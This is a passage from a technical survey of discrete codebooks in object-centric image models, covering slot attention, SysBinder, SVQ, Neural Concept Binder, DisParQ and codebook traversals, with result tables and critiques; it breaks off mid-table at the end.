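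The model was trained only to reconstruct images. The decoder turned each slot into a picture and a mask, then blended the pictures, using the masks to weight them at each pixel. The masks were scored with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well two groupings of pixels agree, from about 0 for random groupings to 100 for a perfect match. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, slot attention scored 98.8, compared with 60.4 for a network that computed the slots directly from the features. It scored 98.5 on greyscale versions of the scenes, so it did not need colour to tell objects apart.

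The same networks process every slot, so a red cube gets the same kind of description whichever slot holds it. All the slots can therefore share a single codebook. But the model isn't explicitly trained to separate objects, and on a dataset of simple block shapes, one run in five divided the images into stripes instead of objects. Locatello and colleagues describe the specialisation of slots as implicit and driven entirely by the task.

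### Dividing a slot into blocks

A slot from slot attention is a single vector in which colour, shape and position may be mixed. Singh and colleagues' model, SysBinder (short for Neural Systematic Binder), builds each slot from several blocks. On CLEVR-Easy it uses 8 blocks of 256 numbers, or 2,048 numbers per slot. Whole slots still compete for features, but the model then splits each slot's update into 8 segments, one per block, and uses a separate GRU to update each block from its segment.

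After each update, the block passes through a "concept memory", a learned list of 64 prototype vectors c_1 to c_64 that belongs to that block. The model compares the block s with every prototype and replaces it with a weighted average:

s ← Σ_k w_k c_k, where w_k = exp(s·c_k ÷ √d) ÷ Σ_l exp(s·c_l ÷ √d)

Here d is the number of values in a block. This is a soft lookup, so if one prototype gets a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, the block becomes a blend of the two. Singh and colleagues found that the weights spread over several prototypes. A block can therefore take infinitely many values, and it has no index for a person to read. To find out what the blocks represented, they had to collect each block's values over many images and sort them into 12 clusters.

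The memory helps to separate properties. When the researchers removed it, the model still divided scenes into objects as well as before, and its slots carried as much information about the objects' properties, but disentanglement and completeness (two of the DCI scores) fell sharply. Replacing the transformer decoder with one that draws each slot separately also caused a large drop. Sharing one memory among all the blocks did less harm, so the researchers conclude that the crucial feature is the independent update and lookup for each block.

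SysBinder scored nearly twice as high as earlier object-based models on disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, though Singh and colleagues call its performance "still far from perfect". It also needed more blocks than there were factors to represent. CLEVR-Easy has three factors (colour, shape and position), but SysBinder scored low with four blocks and much better with eight.

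### Counting the codes

Quantising each slot as a whole, with one code per object, would be simpler, but Wu and colleagues argue that it would need too many codes. With c colours and s shapes, a codebook of whole objects needs c × s entries, because a red cube and a red sphere are different entries. Separate codebooks for colour and shape need only c + s. For five colours and five shapes, that is 25 codes against 10, and the gap widens with each further property.

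| Dataset | Properties counted | One code per object | One codebook per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' example | 5 colours, 5 shapes | 25 | 10 |
| CLEVR-Easy | 8 colours, 3 shapes | 24 | 11 |
| 2D Sprites | 7 colours, 12 shapes | 84 | 19 |
| CLEVR-Hard | 137 colours, 3 shapes, 2 materials | 822 | 142 |

(2D Sprites is a set of pictures of flat coloured shapes.) These counts leave out position. If the model distinguished just 64 positions in CLEVR-Easy, the whole-object codebook would need 24 × 64 = 1,536 codes, and the separate codebooks would need 11 + 64 = 75 in total.

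Separate codebooks also make better use of the training data, because each code applies to more objects. In the example with five colours and five shapes, a code for "red cube" would apply to about one object in 25, and a code for "red" to one in five. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grouped Discrete Representation for Object-Centric Learning*, make the same argument about image patches and add that separate codes show how two things differ. The whole-object indices 7 and 12 show only that two objects are different, whereas the colour and shape pairs (2, 1) and (2, 4) show that they have the same colour but different shapes.

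Zhao and colleagues use two codebooks of 64 entries each to represent 4,096 kinds of patch. They warn that simply cutting a vector into segments may spread one attribute over several segments or put several attributes into one, so they add a learned matrix that rearranges the vector before the cut. SysBinder also applies a learned map, v(x), before it divides the update into segments, so the model can learn to sort the information among them. If a block still ends up holding both colour and shape, its codebook again needs c × s entries.

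### The SVQ algorithm

In the 2023 workshop paper *Object-Centric Semantic Vector Quantization*, Wu, Lee and Ahn presented the Semantic Vector-Quantized autoencoder (SVQ), which replaces SysBinder's soft lookup with a hard one. SVQ later became the image-encoding half of their Neural Language of Thought Model. The description below uses the settings for CLEVR-Easy.

1. The encoder turns an image of 128 by 128 pixels into feature vectors, and the model draws four random slots.
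2. The slots compete for the features, and each receives a weighted average, as in slot attention.
3. The model cuts each average into 8 segments and uses each segment to update the corresponding block. All the first blocks share one GRU, all the second blocks share another, and so on.
4. It replaces each block with the nearest prototype vector from that block's codebook. For block m of slot n, this is the code k that minimises ‖z_nm − C_mk‖, where z_nm is the updated block and C_mk is entry k of codebook m.
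5. The quantised blocks form the slots for the next round. Steps 2 to 4 run three times in all.
6. A one-layer transformer lets the blocks within each slot exchange information, and the model marks each block with its number. A larger transformer then reconstructs the image from the blocks.

All the slots share the same 8 codebooks. Entry 12 of codebook 7 is the same vector whether it describes the first object or the fourth, so if it means "teal" for one object, it should mean "teal" for the others.

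The larger transformer draws the image by predicting patch codes one at a time, from the blocks and the preceding codes. The patch codes come from a separate discrete autoencoder, which represents the image as 1,024 codes, each covering 4 by 4 pixels and chosen from a list of 4,096. SVQ therefore still uses patch codes, but only to draw the picture, while the blocks describe the objects.

Training combines the reconstruction loss with the commitment loss of the VQ-VAE, to which Wu and colleagues give a weight of 50. A running average keeps each codebook up to date. If e is a prototype vector, b the mean of the block vectors newly assigned to it and η a small rate, the update is

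e ← (1 − η)e + ηb

With η = 0.1, a prototype at (1, 0) moves to (0.99, 0.02) if its newly assigned vectors average (0.9, 0.2). The model also restarts rarely used codes to keep each codebook from collapsing. Training on a CLEVR dataset took 400,000 steps and about 80 hours.

The 8 codebooks of 64 codes hold 512 prototype vectors. An object's description combines one code from each codebook, so there are 64⁸ = 2⁴⁸ descriptions, or about 280 trillion. Each index takes 6 bits, so an object takes 48 bits and a scene with four slots takes 192, compared with 12,288 bits for the 1,024 patch codes. The number of indices depends on the number of slots and blocks, so it doesn't grow with image size. Objects in CLEVR-Easy have only 24 combinations of colour and shape, so most of the capacity can go to position or to several codes that mean the same thing.

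Hard lookups did little harm to object segmentation on plain scenes. The table gives the ARI for object pixels. SLATE, an earlier model, combines undivided slots with a transformer decoder.

| Dataset | Slot attention | SLATE | SysBinder | SVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | 85.9 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| CLEVR-Hard | 81.3 | 76.8 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| CLEVR-Tex | 24.7 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |

On the textured scenes, SVQ scored about seven points lower than SysBinder. Much of the gain over plain slot attention on these scenes seems to come from the transformer decoder, since SLATE also has one and gets much of the gain without using blocks.

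### One code for the whole object

Wu and colleagues tested the counting argument by running SVQ with a single block, so that each slot held one code. They tuned the codebook size, but the model failed on both datasets. On CLEVR-Easy, the slots did not separate the objects and the model could not reconstruct the image. On 2D Sprites, one slot captured all the objects, and the reconstruction was still wrong.

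The result fits the argument, but the number of colours and shapes can't be the whole explanation, since CLEVR-Easy has only 24 combinations. A single code must also represent position. Another likely cause is that SVQ quantises slots during the attention rounds. Two slots with the same code have the same query, so they receive the same share of the features and the same update, and remain identical in every later round. Two objects that look alike could easily cause this when each slot has only one code, whereas with eight codes per slot, a difference in one block is enough to keep the slots distinct.

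Codebooks of whole objects can work when the codes are used for an easier task. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a codebook of 512 prototype objects to avoid splitting one object among several slots. Slot attention uses a fixed number of slots, so in a picture with few objects it may split one train among three slots. MetaSlot runs slot attention once and matches each slot to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps one and drops the others. It then runs slot attention again, starting from the remaining prototypes.

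MetaSlot's final slots are continuous. A prototype only has to represent roughly what kind of thing is present, and the second run fills in colour, position and everything else from the image. On COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, prototype 268 led to slots for keyboards and prototype 240 to slots for umbrellas. MetaSlot scored an ARI of 40.3 on object pixels, compared with 38.6 for ordinary slot attention and 38.2 for a version that did not drop duplicates.

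These codes resemble object categories and do not separate a truck's colour from its shape. The rule for duplicates is also risky, because two separate trucks may match the same prototype, just as two halves of one truck do. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report better overall scores on COCO, where many pictures contain several objects of the same kind.

### How many blocks, and how many codes

To choose the number of blocks and codes, Wu and colleagues tested SVQ on 2D Sprites pictures with three objects. Every picture in this set follows the rule that exactly one object has a property no other object shares. After training SVQ, they trained a second network, the prior, to produce new sequences of codes, and SVQ's decoder turned these into pictures. They inspected 128 pictures from each model and counted how many obeyed the rule. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID),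 which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from the real ones in overall appearance (lower is better).

| Blocks per slot | FID | Pictures that obey the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 465.6 | 0% |
| 2 | 80.7 | 2% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 76% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 75% |
| 16 | 7.2 | 55% |
| 32 | 8.7 | 55% |

| Codes per codebook | FID | Pictures that obey the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.3 | 77% |
| 64 | 6.6 | 75% |
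| 96 | 6.6 | 52% |
| 128 | 7.6 | 48% |
| 256 | 8.7 | 33% |

With 128 pictures per model, a gap of one or two percentage points is one or two pictures, so 4 blocks and 8 blocks did equally well. The failures at 1 and 2 blocks and the decline at larger sizes are far too big to be due to chance in which pictures were chosen.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from the prior, which they kept at the same size throughout. With six slots, going from 8 blocks to 32 lengthens the sequence the prior has to learn from 48 codes to 192. The FID supports this explanation, because the pictures still looked right while more of them broke the rule. Larger codebooks may also make the rule harder to learn, because it depends on which properties match, and 2D Sprites has only 7 colours and 12 shapes. A codebook of 256 may contain many codes for the same blue, and the prior would have to learn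 that they are interchangeable.

Neither test measures how cleanly the blocks separate colour from shape, so the best setting for generating pictures may not be the best one for reading the codes.

With only 4 or 16 codes per codebook, SVQ did not train properly and its reconstructions came out black. Sixteen codes are enough to give each of 12 shapes or 7 colours its own code, so the model evidently needs more codes for training than for describing either property perfectly.

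### Nothing ties a block to a human category

SVQ's training includes no reference to colour or shape. The 8 blocks have the same size and design, and differ only in their random starting values. Block 7 may represent colour in one run and another block may do so in the next, so a person has to find out which. Wu and colleagues attribute the specialisation of blocks to the codebooks that all the slots share. Sharing gives a block the same codes for every object, but it does not determine what those codes represent.

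The codebook sizes don't force a separation either. CLEVR-Easy's 24 combinations of colour and shape would fit into a single codebook of 64, so one block could hold both properties without losing anything. CLEVR-Hard's 137 colours, however, don't fit into a codebook of 64, so SVQ must either merge some colours or spread colour over at least two blocks. Even if a block holds only colour, its codes may not divide colours where people do.

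Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, criticise the assumption that objects divide evenly into blocks. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the true properties of objects from their slots, though the order of the blocks is arbitrary and their values may be shifted by a constant. The proof takes the slots as given and assumes that the properties vary independently, that the values of each property form bell-shaped clusters, and that each property adds its own contribution to the slot. It also requires that the number of values of one property never equals the product of the numbers for two others. This presumably excludes cases in which a property with 24 values could be mistaken for a combination of one with 3 and one with 8.

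SVQ does not meet these conditions, and CLEVR images violate at least one of them. Closer objects look bigger, so an object's apparent size depends on its position, and one of SVQ's blocks controlled both. SysBinder also has trouble with size. When Gandhi and colleagues swapped blocks between objects in CLEVR-Hard, even its best run had trouble exchanging the objects' sizes.

LinSlot trains the slots first and then searches them for properties. It scores higher than SysBinder for disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, and its results vary less between runs, but its blocks are still soft mixtures of prototypes.

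Slots have some structure that corresponds to properties even in a model without blocks or codebooks, and the idea relies on this. Gandhi and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one property of one object, such as a cube that is red in one image and blue in the other, and subtracted the object's slot in one image from its slot in the other. They then compared this difference with the difference for another object with the same change. On CLEVR-Easy, with plain slot attention, the two differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), compared with 0.22 for changes in different properties.

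## Extracting discrete codes from a model that has already been trained

SVQ and the VQ-VAE quantise their vectors throughout training, so their networks must learn while the codebook is still changing. Another approach is to train a model with continuous vectors, then group those vectors and use each group as a code. The Neural Concept Binder (NCB) does this for object properties. In 2026, researchers tried related methods on large pretrained models of images and video.

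### Clustering the blocks

NCB builds on SysBinder, whose continuous blocks have no index to read. *Neural Concept Binder* describes how to add one in five steps.

1. The researchers train SysBinder to reconstruct images, using its published settings. This takes most of the computing time, about 108 GPU-hours.
2. They run the trained encoder on images of single objects. From each image they keep the slot with the highest attention value, because the other slots may describe only background. On 2,000 images, this rule agreed with the true object masks 99.45% of the time.
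3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups the vectors from each block separately, so every block gets its own set of clusters.
4. For each cluster, the researchers store the average vector and some typical members, called exemplars, along with the cluster's number.
5. For a new image, the encoder produces continuous blocks. NCB compares each block with the vectors stored for that block and outputs the cluster number of the nearest one.

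An object's description is then a list of 8 cluster numbers on CLEVR-Easy or 16 on CLEVR, instead of 2,048 decimals. Each cluster is labeled with its block's letter and its own number, so H5 is cluster 5 of block H.

HDBSCAN finds groups of vectors that lie close together, separated by emptier regions. It first links only very close vectors, then gradually allows longer links and records which groups merge. Groups that stay separate over a wide range of distances become the clusters. SVQ needs a codebook size before training, but HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data. It still needs other settings, such as the minimum cluster size, and the researchers chose these with a score that uses no labels. Most blocks had at most 20 clusters on CLEVR-Easy and at most 50 on CLEVR. Both limits are well above the 8 colours and 3 shapes in these datasets, so several clusters can stand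 for the same colour.

The exemplars help when a cluster is long and thin. Suppose one cluster contains (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), with an average of (2, 0), and another has an average of (4, 1.5). A new block at (3.8, 0.4) is 1.84 from the first average and 1.12 from the second, so a lookup that used only averages would assign it to the second cluster. A lookup with exemplars assigns it to the first, because the nearest stored vector is (4, 0), at a distance of 0.45. In practice the gain was small. A classifier that learned CLEVR-Easy properties from 20 labelled objects was right 94.2% of the time with exemplars and 90.5% without them, and results varied by several points between runs.

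### Inspecting and revising the codes

A person can inspect NCB's codes in four ways.

- Implicit inspection shows examples of one code, either exemplars from the store or other images that receive the same code.
- Comparative inspection shows examples of two codes side by side, to help a person see why an object received H5 and not H1.
- Interventional inspection replaces one block of an object with an exemplar from another cluster and decodes the result, to show what the object would look like with the other code.
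- Similarity inspection measures the distance between clusters. If two clusters are close together but their examples look unrelated to a person, the encoder has probably organised that block badly.

In one model trained on CLEVR-Easy, examples from block 2 showed three clusters for shapes and a fourth with no clear meaning. Block 8 represented colour, but one of its clusters was ambiguous and two others both contained purple objects.

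A person can fix such faults by editing the store, without retraining the network. They can merge the two purple clusters by giving all the stored vectors in one cluster the other's number. They can delete a cluster by removing its vectors, and objects that used to match those vectors will then match the nearest remaining one. They can add a cluster by encoding some objects that share a property and storing their blocks under a new number.

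The researchers tested additions with position, which CLEVR records as a continuous value. HDBSCAN did not produce useful position codes, and some of the blocks with by far the most clusters encoded position. To simulate a person who needed only "left" and "right", the researchers either merged the existing clusters into two groups or replaced the block's store with examples of objects on each side. After either change, a classifier could easily read left and right from the codes, so the continuous block had kept information that the original codes did not represent clearly. The test used only one trained model.

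### Solving Sudoku from pictures

A symbolic program can use NCB's codes directly, and the paper introduces CLEVR-Sudoku to test this. In each puzzle, pictures of objects replace the digits. For example, the pictures for 1 might all show yellow spheres, and those for 2 might all show green cubes. The solver gets one to ten example pictures per digit. A decision tree learns which codes go with which digit and reads the 51 filled cells, and an ordinary Sudoku program fills in the other 30.

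One misread cell can make a puzzle unsolvable. If the solver read each picture correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read all 51 correctly in about 60% of puzzles (0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.60). The test therefore magnifies small differences in accuracy.

With ten examples per digit, NCB's codes led to a solution in about 50% of puzzles, compared with about 61% for a slot attention encoder trained on labelled object properties. These figures average the results for the CLEVR-Easy version of the test, in which only colour and shape distinguish the digits, and the CLEVR version, which adds size and material. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three training runs.

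| Source of the codes | CLEVR-Easy, 1 example | CLEVR-Easy, 10 examples | CLEVR, 1 example | CLEVR, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True properties | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised encoder | 35.2 | 44.4 | 54.9 | 77.7 |
| SysBinder's own prototypes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NCB | 6.1 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| NCB, revised by GPT-4 | 34.6 | 61.8 | 1.1 | 27.8 |
| NCB, revised by a simulated human | 54.4 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 49.0 |

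NCB did better than the supervised encoder on CLEVR-Easy but much worse on CLEVR. The researchers suggest that in CLEVR-Easy several digits often share a colour or shape, so one mistake about a property can affect several digits, and that NCB's surplus codes reduce the effect of such mistakes. NCB also needs more examples. With one example per digit, the decision tree may be trained on only one of several codes for purple, with nothing to indicate that the others mean the same thing.

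For the third row, the researchers replaced each block in the SysBinder models with the nearest of SysBinder's own prototypes. The decision tree misclassified about 88% of the digits, as random guessing among nine digits would. This is hard to explain, since similar codes predicted colour and shape far better than chance in another of the paper's tests. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that clustering is better than using SysBinder's existing prototypes.

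The researchers used GPT-4, a 2023 language model that can also read images, to revise the clusters. They asked it to describe the exemplars of each cluster, then deleted clusters whose descriptions had no property in common and merged clusters that shared a property. With one example per digit on CLEVR-Easy, this raised the share of solved puzzles from 6% to 35%. With ten examples on CLEVR, it lowered the share from 38% to 28%. Because GPT-4 described objects inconsistently, the procedure removed or merged clusters that carried useful information. A newer model might do better, but the merging rule is also crude, because two clusters can share one property and differ in another.

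The "human" revisions, which involved no people, helped in all four columns. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict the true object properties from the codes, then deleted the codes it hardly used. The results show how much a well-informed editor could gain by deleting codes, but someone looking at pictures might not pick the same ones.

### Codes with several meanings

The researchers also used NCB's codes to explain a neural network's decisions. They trained a classifier on a version of CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset in which an object's properties determine the image's class. They estimated how much each code contributed to the classifier's decisions and interpreted the most important codes by looking at examples.

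| Rule for the class | Important codes and their interpretation | Overall interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube | C4: grey; H5: red or grey; K5: large; O13: grey; P6: grey | A large grey object |
| Small metal cube | B4: cube; D4: small; H1: small; I1: small; K1: small | A small cube |
| Large blue sphere | B1: sphere; C7: blue; H4: blue; O1: small or blue; P2: blue, green or purple | A blue sphere |

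H5 means "red or grey", so an object's colour cannot be determined from that code alone. A single colour can also have several codes, as C4, O13 and P6 all mean grey. Block H mixes properties, since its codes stand for a size in one row of the table and for colours in the other two. Blocks B, C and K seem to encode a single property each (shape, colour and size respectively), although the table shows only two codes from each block.

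Each overall interpretation also leaves out one part of the true rule. The codes may not be at fault, because "large and grey" is enough to distinguish the first class from the other two, so the classifier did not need to use the cube shape.

Readable codes also let researchers remove a shortcut. In another version of the dataset, every large cube in the first class is grey in training but can have any colour in the test. A classifier can then learn "grey" instead of the intended rule. The classifier that used NCB's codes scored 99.2% on held-out images with the same link between class and colour, but only 79.3% on the test images without it. The researchers then set the codes for grey to zero and retrained the classifier. This raised test accuracy more than an established method that penalises a classifier for relying on the wrong inputs, though they showed this for only one trained model.

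This kind of repair is less precise because the codes' meanings overlap. In the model from the table, removing grey would require zeroing at least four codes, and zeroing H5 would also remove some information about red.

### Parts and attributes from a frozen image model

SysBinder learned from computer-rendered scenes, but the same idea can apply to large models trained on photographs. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv2, an image encoder trained on unlabelled photographs, without changing its weights. The method describes an image by its parts, such as a wheel or a dog's nose, and by how each part looks.

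1. DINOv2 turns the image into feature vectors, and a second frozen network refines them to a grid of 32 by 32.
2. DisParQ compares each feature vector z_u with a learned list of 1,024 prototype vectors w_n, using the squared distance ‖z_u − w_n‖². It keeps the 16 prototypes that fit the image best overall and assigns each grid cell to one of them. These prototypes are the part concepts.
3. For each part, it averages the features of the region to get z̄ and subtracts the prototype: r = z̄/‖z̄‖ − w/‖w‖. If w represents a typical wheel, r describes how this wheel differs from it. Pardyl and colleagues call the encoded difference an attribute.
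4. A decoder receives the part concept, attribute and location for every cell. It learns to predict the single vector with which DINOv2 summarises the whole image, so the training needs no class labels or text.

The method first learns the part concepts while the attributes remain continuous, then fixes the part concepts and quantises the attributes. It turns each difference r into 768 numbers, splits them into 16 groups, and replaces each group with the nearest of 64 entries in that group's codebook. This is product quantisation, and it resembles SVQ's use of a separate codebook for each block. Each part concept has its own 16 codebooks, so the attributes of wheels and noses do not have to share entries.

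The discrete description preserved almost all the information needed to classify photographs. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on a model's output) reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet with DisParQ and 83.4% with DINOv2 itself.

To measure how much quantising the attributes reduces performance, Pardyl and colleagues trained the second stage in several ways, each time from the same part concepts and for the same duration. They used PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled parts. The nearest-neighbour test classifies an image by the 20 most similar training images. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how highly a search ranks images of the same class. The first row of the table gives percentages, and the others give the change in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

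| Attributes | Bits per part | Linear probe | Nearest neighbour | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 codes, each from a list of 64 | 96 | 88.97 | 87.47 | 74.08 |
| Continuous | not limited | +0.46 | +0.71 | −0.31 |
| 1 code from a list of 64 | 6 | −1.69 | −1.85 | −0.58 |
| None | 0 | −12.24 | −11.67 | −11.14 |

Replacing the quantised attributes with continuous ones changed the test scores little and made image search slightly worse. It also reduced the decoder's mismatch with DINOv2's summary vector from 0.076 to 0.042, so quantisation had removed information that hardly affected these scores.

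The quantisation with almost no loss in performance is hard for a person to interpret. Its sixteen codes from lists of 64 allow 2⁹⁶ combinations for each part, and nothing in the training encourages one of the 16 groups to hold colour and another shape. The version with a single code from a list of 64 would be much easier to go through, and it loses less than two points in each test. Each code would still combine colour, shape and other properties into one description of a part's overall look.

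People found the part concepts fairly consistent. In a study with 120 participants, they matched a part concept to the correct one of four regions in a new image 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 53% for two other methods and 25% for guessing. The study did not test the attribute codes. Each DINOv2 feature vector can also carry information about its surroundings, so the code for a region marked "wheel" may depend on pixels outside the wheel.

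The usual problems of learning a codebook remained when the encoder was frozen. When Pardyl and colleagues stopped replacing idle prototypes, the regions matched labelled parts less well, and their purity score fell by 13 points. Enlarging the codebook from 1,024 to 8,192 prototypes made each prototype purer but lowered the score for marking the same part across images from 16.3 to 5.8, probably because different codes marked the same part in different images.

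### Looking for symbols in a frozen video model

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) asked whether symbols are already present in V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. The model has no decoder to turn its representations back into pixels, so a person cannot change a code and look at the result. Liu instead attached a small codebook to the frozen model and tested whether different actions produced different codes.

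The experiment used 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching, about ten per action. V-JEPA 2 turned each video into 1,568 vectors, each covering a small patch across two frames. Liu trained a linear map and a codebook of eight entries on these vectors, without labels, and gave each video the code that occurred most often in it. The three comparisons were meant to isolate differences in grip, object shape and the timing of motion.

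| Comparison | Mutual information | Reported p-value | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | 0.036 bits | 0.00012 | 0.19 |
| Kite flying and high jumping | 0.036 bits | 0.00012 | 0.19 |
| Marching and archery | 0.117 bits | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.34 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical ones to 1. Liu reports the mutual information as 1.2 to 3.9% of three bits, the most that a code from a list of eight can carry. Telling two equally common actions apart takes only one bit, and the codes supply 3.6 to 11.7% of that.

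Code 5 was the most common code for all five actions, each of which had ten videos. All ten archery videos received it, as did nine of the bowling videos, and the other bowling video received code 4. If only one video out of twenty has a different code, it must fall in one of the two groups, so this difference is no evidence that the actions differ. Marching had about three videos with other codes and archery had none, but randomly shuffling those twenty videos would put all three in the same group about one time in five.

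The tiny p-values come from counting the 1,568 vectors of a video as independent observations. Liu acknowledges this and says the real sample size is closer to the number of videos. Liu also reports that the mutual information is at least 3.6 million times higher than for random noise. The mutual information for noise was almost zero, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the constant 10⁻⁸ that the formula adds to avoid dividing by zero.

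Three other problems weaken the result further. Liu changed the design after an earlier version, which averaged the vectors within each time step, found no significant difference between archery and bowling (p = 0.357). The videos also differ in setting, since archery takes place outdoors and bowling indoors. Finally, vector quantisation divides even a smooth cloud of points into regions, so the existence of codes does not show that the model's representations form separate groups. Liu raises the last two problems.

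Liu interprets the shared code as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions with a common physical core and encodes their differences as small shifts. This is possible, but a codebook too small to separate the actions would give the same result. Under either explanation, "symbol" is too strong a word, because a symbol for an action or a physical property should appear when it is present and be absent otherwise, and code 5 appears for everything. The experiment shows that one can attach a codebook to V-JEPA 2 without the codebook collapsing to a single entry, but not that the model contains symbols.

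### What depends on the continuous model

Training a model with continuous representations and extracting the codes afterwards avoids the difficulty of learning through hard choices. In the NCB paper, SysBinder learned nothing useful when it had to make almost completely hard choices from the start. In the paper's own comparison, NCB's codes also predicted object properties better than those of Wu and colleagues' model. Clustering after training takes a few hours on ordinary processors, so a researcher can repeat it with other settings or for a new purpose. Retraining a model as large as DINOv2 from scratch with a codebook would take far more computation.

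However, the codes inherit the faults of the continuous model. If a block mixes colour with size, clustering it will produce codes such as "small or blue", and no choice of clusters will make the block encode colour alone. The Sudoku results show how much this matters. On CLEVR with ten examples, NCB solved 38% of puzzles on average, but the standard deviation across its three training runs was 27 points. The average rose to 49% after the simulated human revisions, and to 73% when the researchers also left out models whose blocks were poorly organised, close to the supervised encoder's 78%.

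Training the encoder for less time had a milder effect. With 50 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of about 500, the accuracy of a classifier that learned CLEVR properties from 20 labelled objects fell from 88.6% to 83.5%. Replacing the HDBSCAN clustering method with k-means, a simpler algorithm, lowered accuracy with 20 labelled objects to 73.5%, but the two methods did equally well with 2,000.

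The approaches also differ in whether the network uses the codes. SVQ's decoder receives only quantised blocks, so a good reconstruction shows that the codes contain enough information to redraw the scene. DisParQ's decoder also receives only discrete descriptions, but it rebuilds DINOv2's summary rather than the picture. V-JEPA 2 never uses the codes that Liu attached to it. NCB's decoder works with continuous blocks, so a good reconstruction doesn't show what the codes contain. Even in interventional inspection, the decoder receives a stored exemplar rather than a cluster number, so swapping in a "purple" exemplar may also bring in a particular shade, or some trace of size, that the code does not record.

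## Codebook traversals: changing one code and looking at the result

A codebook traversal tests what a code does by replacing it with other codes from the same codebook while everything else stays fixed. It is the discrete version of a latent traversal, in which researchers gradually increase one latent variable and decode an image at each step. A swap in SVQ changes exactly one symbol in the scene's description, whereas NCB's interventional inspection inserts a stored vector.

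### The procedure

For a CLEVR-Easy scene, which SVQ describes with four slots of 8 codes each, a traversal runs as follows.

1. Encode the image to get its 32 codes.
2. Decode the codes unchanged to get a reference picture. This already differs slightly from the original image, so comparing later pictures with the original would confuse the effect of a swap with ordinary reconstruction error.
3. Pick one slot and one block.
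4. Replace the code in that block with another entry from the block's codebook, and keep the other 31 codes.
5. Decode the new set of codes and compare the result with the reference picture. Note what changed in the chosen object and whether anything changed elsewhere.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the remaining entries, then for other blocks, slots and images.

Each codebook has 64 entries, so a complete traversal of one scene takes 4 × 8 × 63 = 2,016 swaps. Papers usually print a small selection of the resulting images in a grid.

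### SVQ on one CLEVR-Easy scene

Wu and colleagues published traversals of a single scene. They swapped codes in two slots, one for a teal ball and one for a grey cylinder, and showed the same 16 codes for each block. They described three of the eight blocks.

| Block | What the swaps changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Left or right placement |
| 3 | Placement, including nearer or farther, together with size |
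| 7 | Colour only |

Swapping a code in one slot did not change the other objects. Block 7 came closest to the ideal of one codebook for one property. The same code seemed to give the ball and the cylinder the same colour, and their shape, size and position stayed the same. But there were some inconsistencies, and in one picture the cylinder vanished.

Wu and colleagues do not explain the missing cylinder. The encoder may rarely use the code, in which case the decoder had little training with it. Or the code may be common but never have occurred with the cylinder's other seven codes. Counting how often the encoder uses the code and trying it on other cylinders would help distinguish these explanations.

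One suggested explanation for block 3 is that perspective links size to placement. All objects in CLEVR-Easy have the same real size, so a code that moves the cylinder forward also has to enlarge it in the image. Block 3 may therefore represent something close to depth. Traversals on CLEVR-Hard, where real size also varies, could test this. A model with separate blocks for size and depth should be able to enlarge an object without moving it.

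### Collecting the objects that share a code

Another way to interpret a code is to look at the objects the encoder assigns it to. Wu and colleagues ran SVQ on 1,000 images and, for each code, collected the objects whose slots contained it. SVQ's codes don't have to be clustered first, unlike SysBinder's continuous blocks.

Wu and colleagues show the groups of objects for three codes from block 7 and three from block 3. The block 7 groups contained grey, purple and teal objects, matching the colours the same codes had produced in the traversal. This is good evidence about these three codes, but it doesn't cover the other 61 in the codebook. The block 3 codes seemed to group objects only by size, whereas the traversal had also shown changes in placement. Wu and colleagues call the two results consistent, which is true if the block represents depth, but someone who had seen only the groups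 would have labelled the block "size".

The two checks can disagree because collecting objects shows what leads the encoder to choose a code, while swapping codes shows what the decoder draws when it receives one. Suppose that every cube in a dataset is red and nothing else is. The objects that share a certain code may all be red cubes, so collecting them cannot show whether the code stands for the colour, the shape or both, but if swapping the code turns the cube blue, the code controls colour.

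A code can also have a clear pattern in the collection but no effect in a traversal. For example, the encoder might reliably give shiny objects a certain code in one block while the decoder takes the material from another block. The code would then carry information about shininess, but editing it would not make a shiny object matte.

### Heatmaps in three-dimensional scenes

*OpenGaFF* (Li, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2026) applied the collecting approach to 3D scenes reconstructed from photographs. Its model represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and describes each part of the scene by blending entries from a codebook. The entries start as clusters of features from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. For each entry, a heatmap shows its weight at every pixel.

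The OpenGaFF paper examines whether single codebook entries have meanings or whether meaning arises only from combinations. It compares OpenGaFF with an earlier model, LangSplatV2, on a scene of figurines. Two of LangSplatV2's entries responded to the same green toy chair, and another responded to a red apple, a green apple and parts of the background. OpenGaFF had one entry for the red apple and another for the green chair.

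This clarity depends on penalizing the entropy of each pixel's weights during training, −Σ_j A_j log A_j, where A_j is the weight on entry j. The penalty is 0.69 for a pixel that divides its weight equally between two entries and 0.06 for one that puts 99% on a single entry. Li and colleagues tried three strengths of this penalty.

| Strength of the penalty | What an entry typically responded to |
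|---|---|
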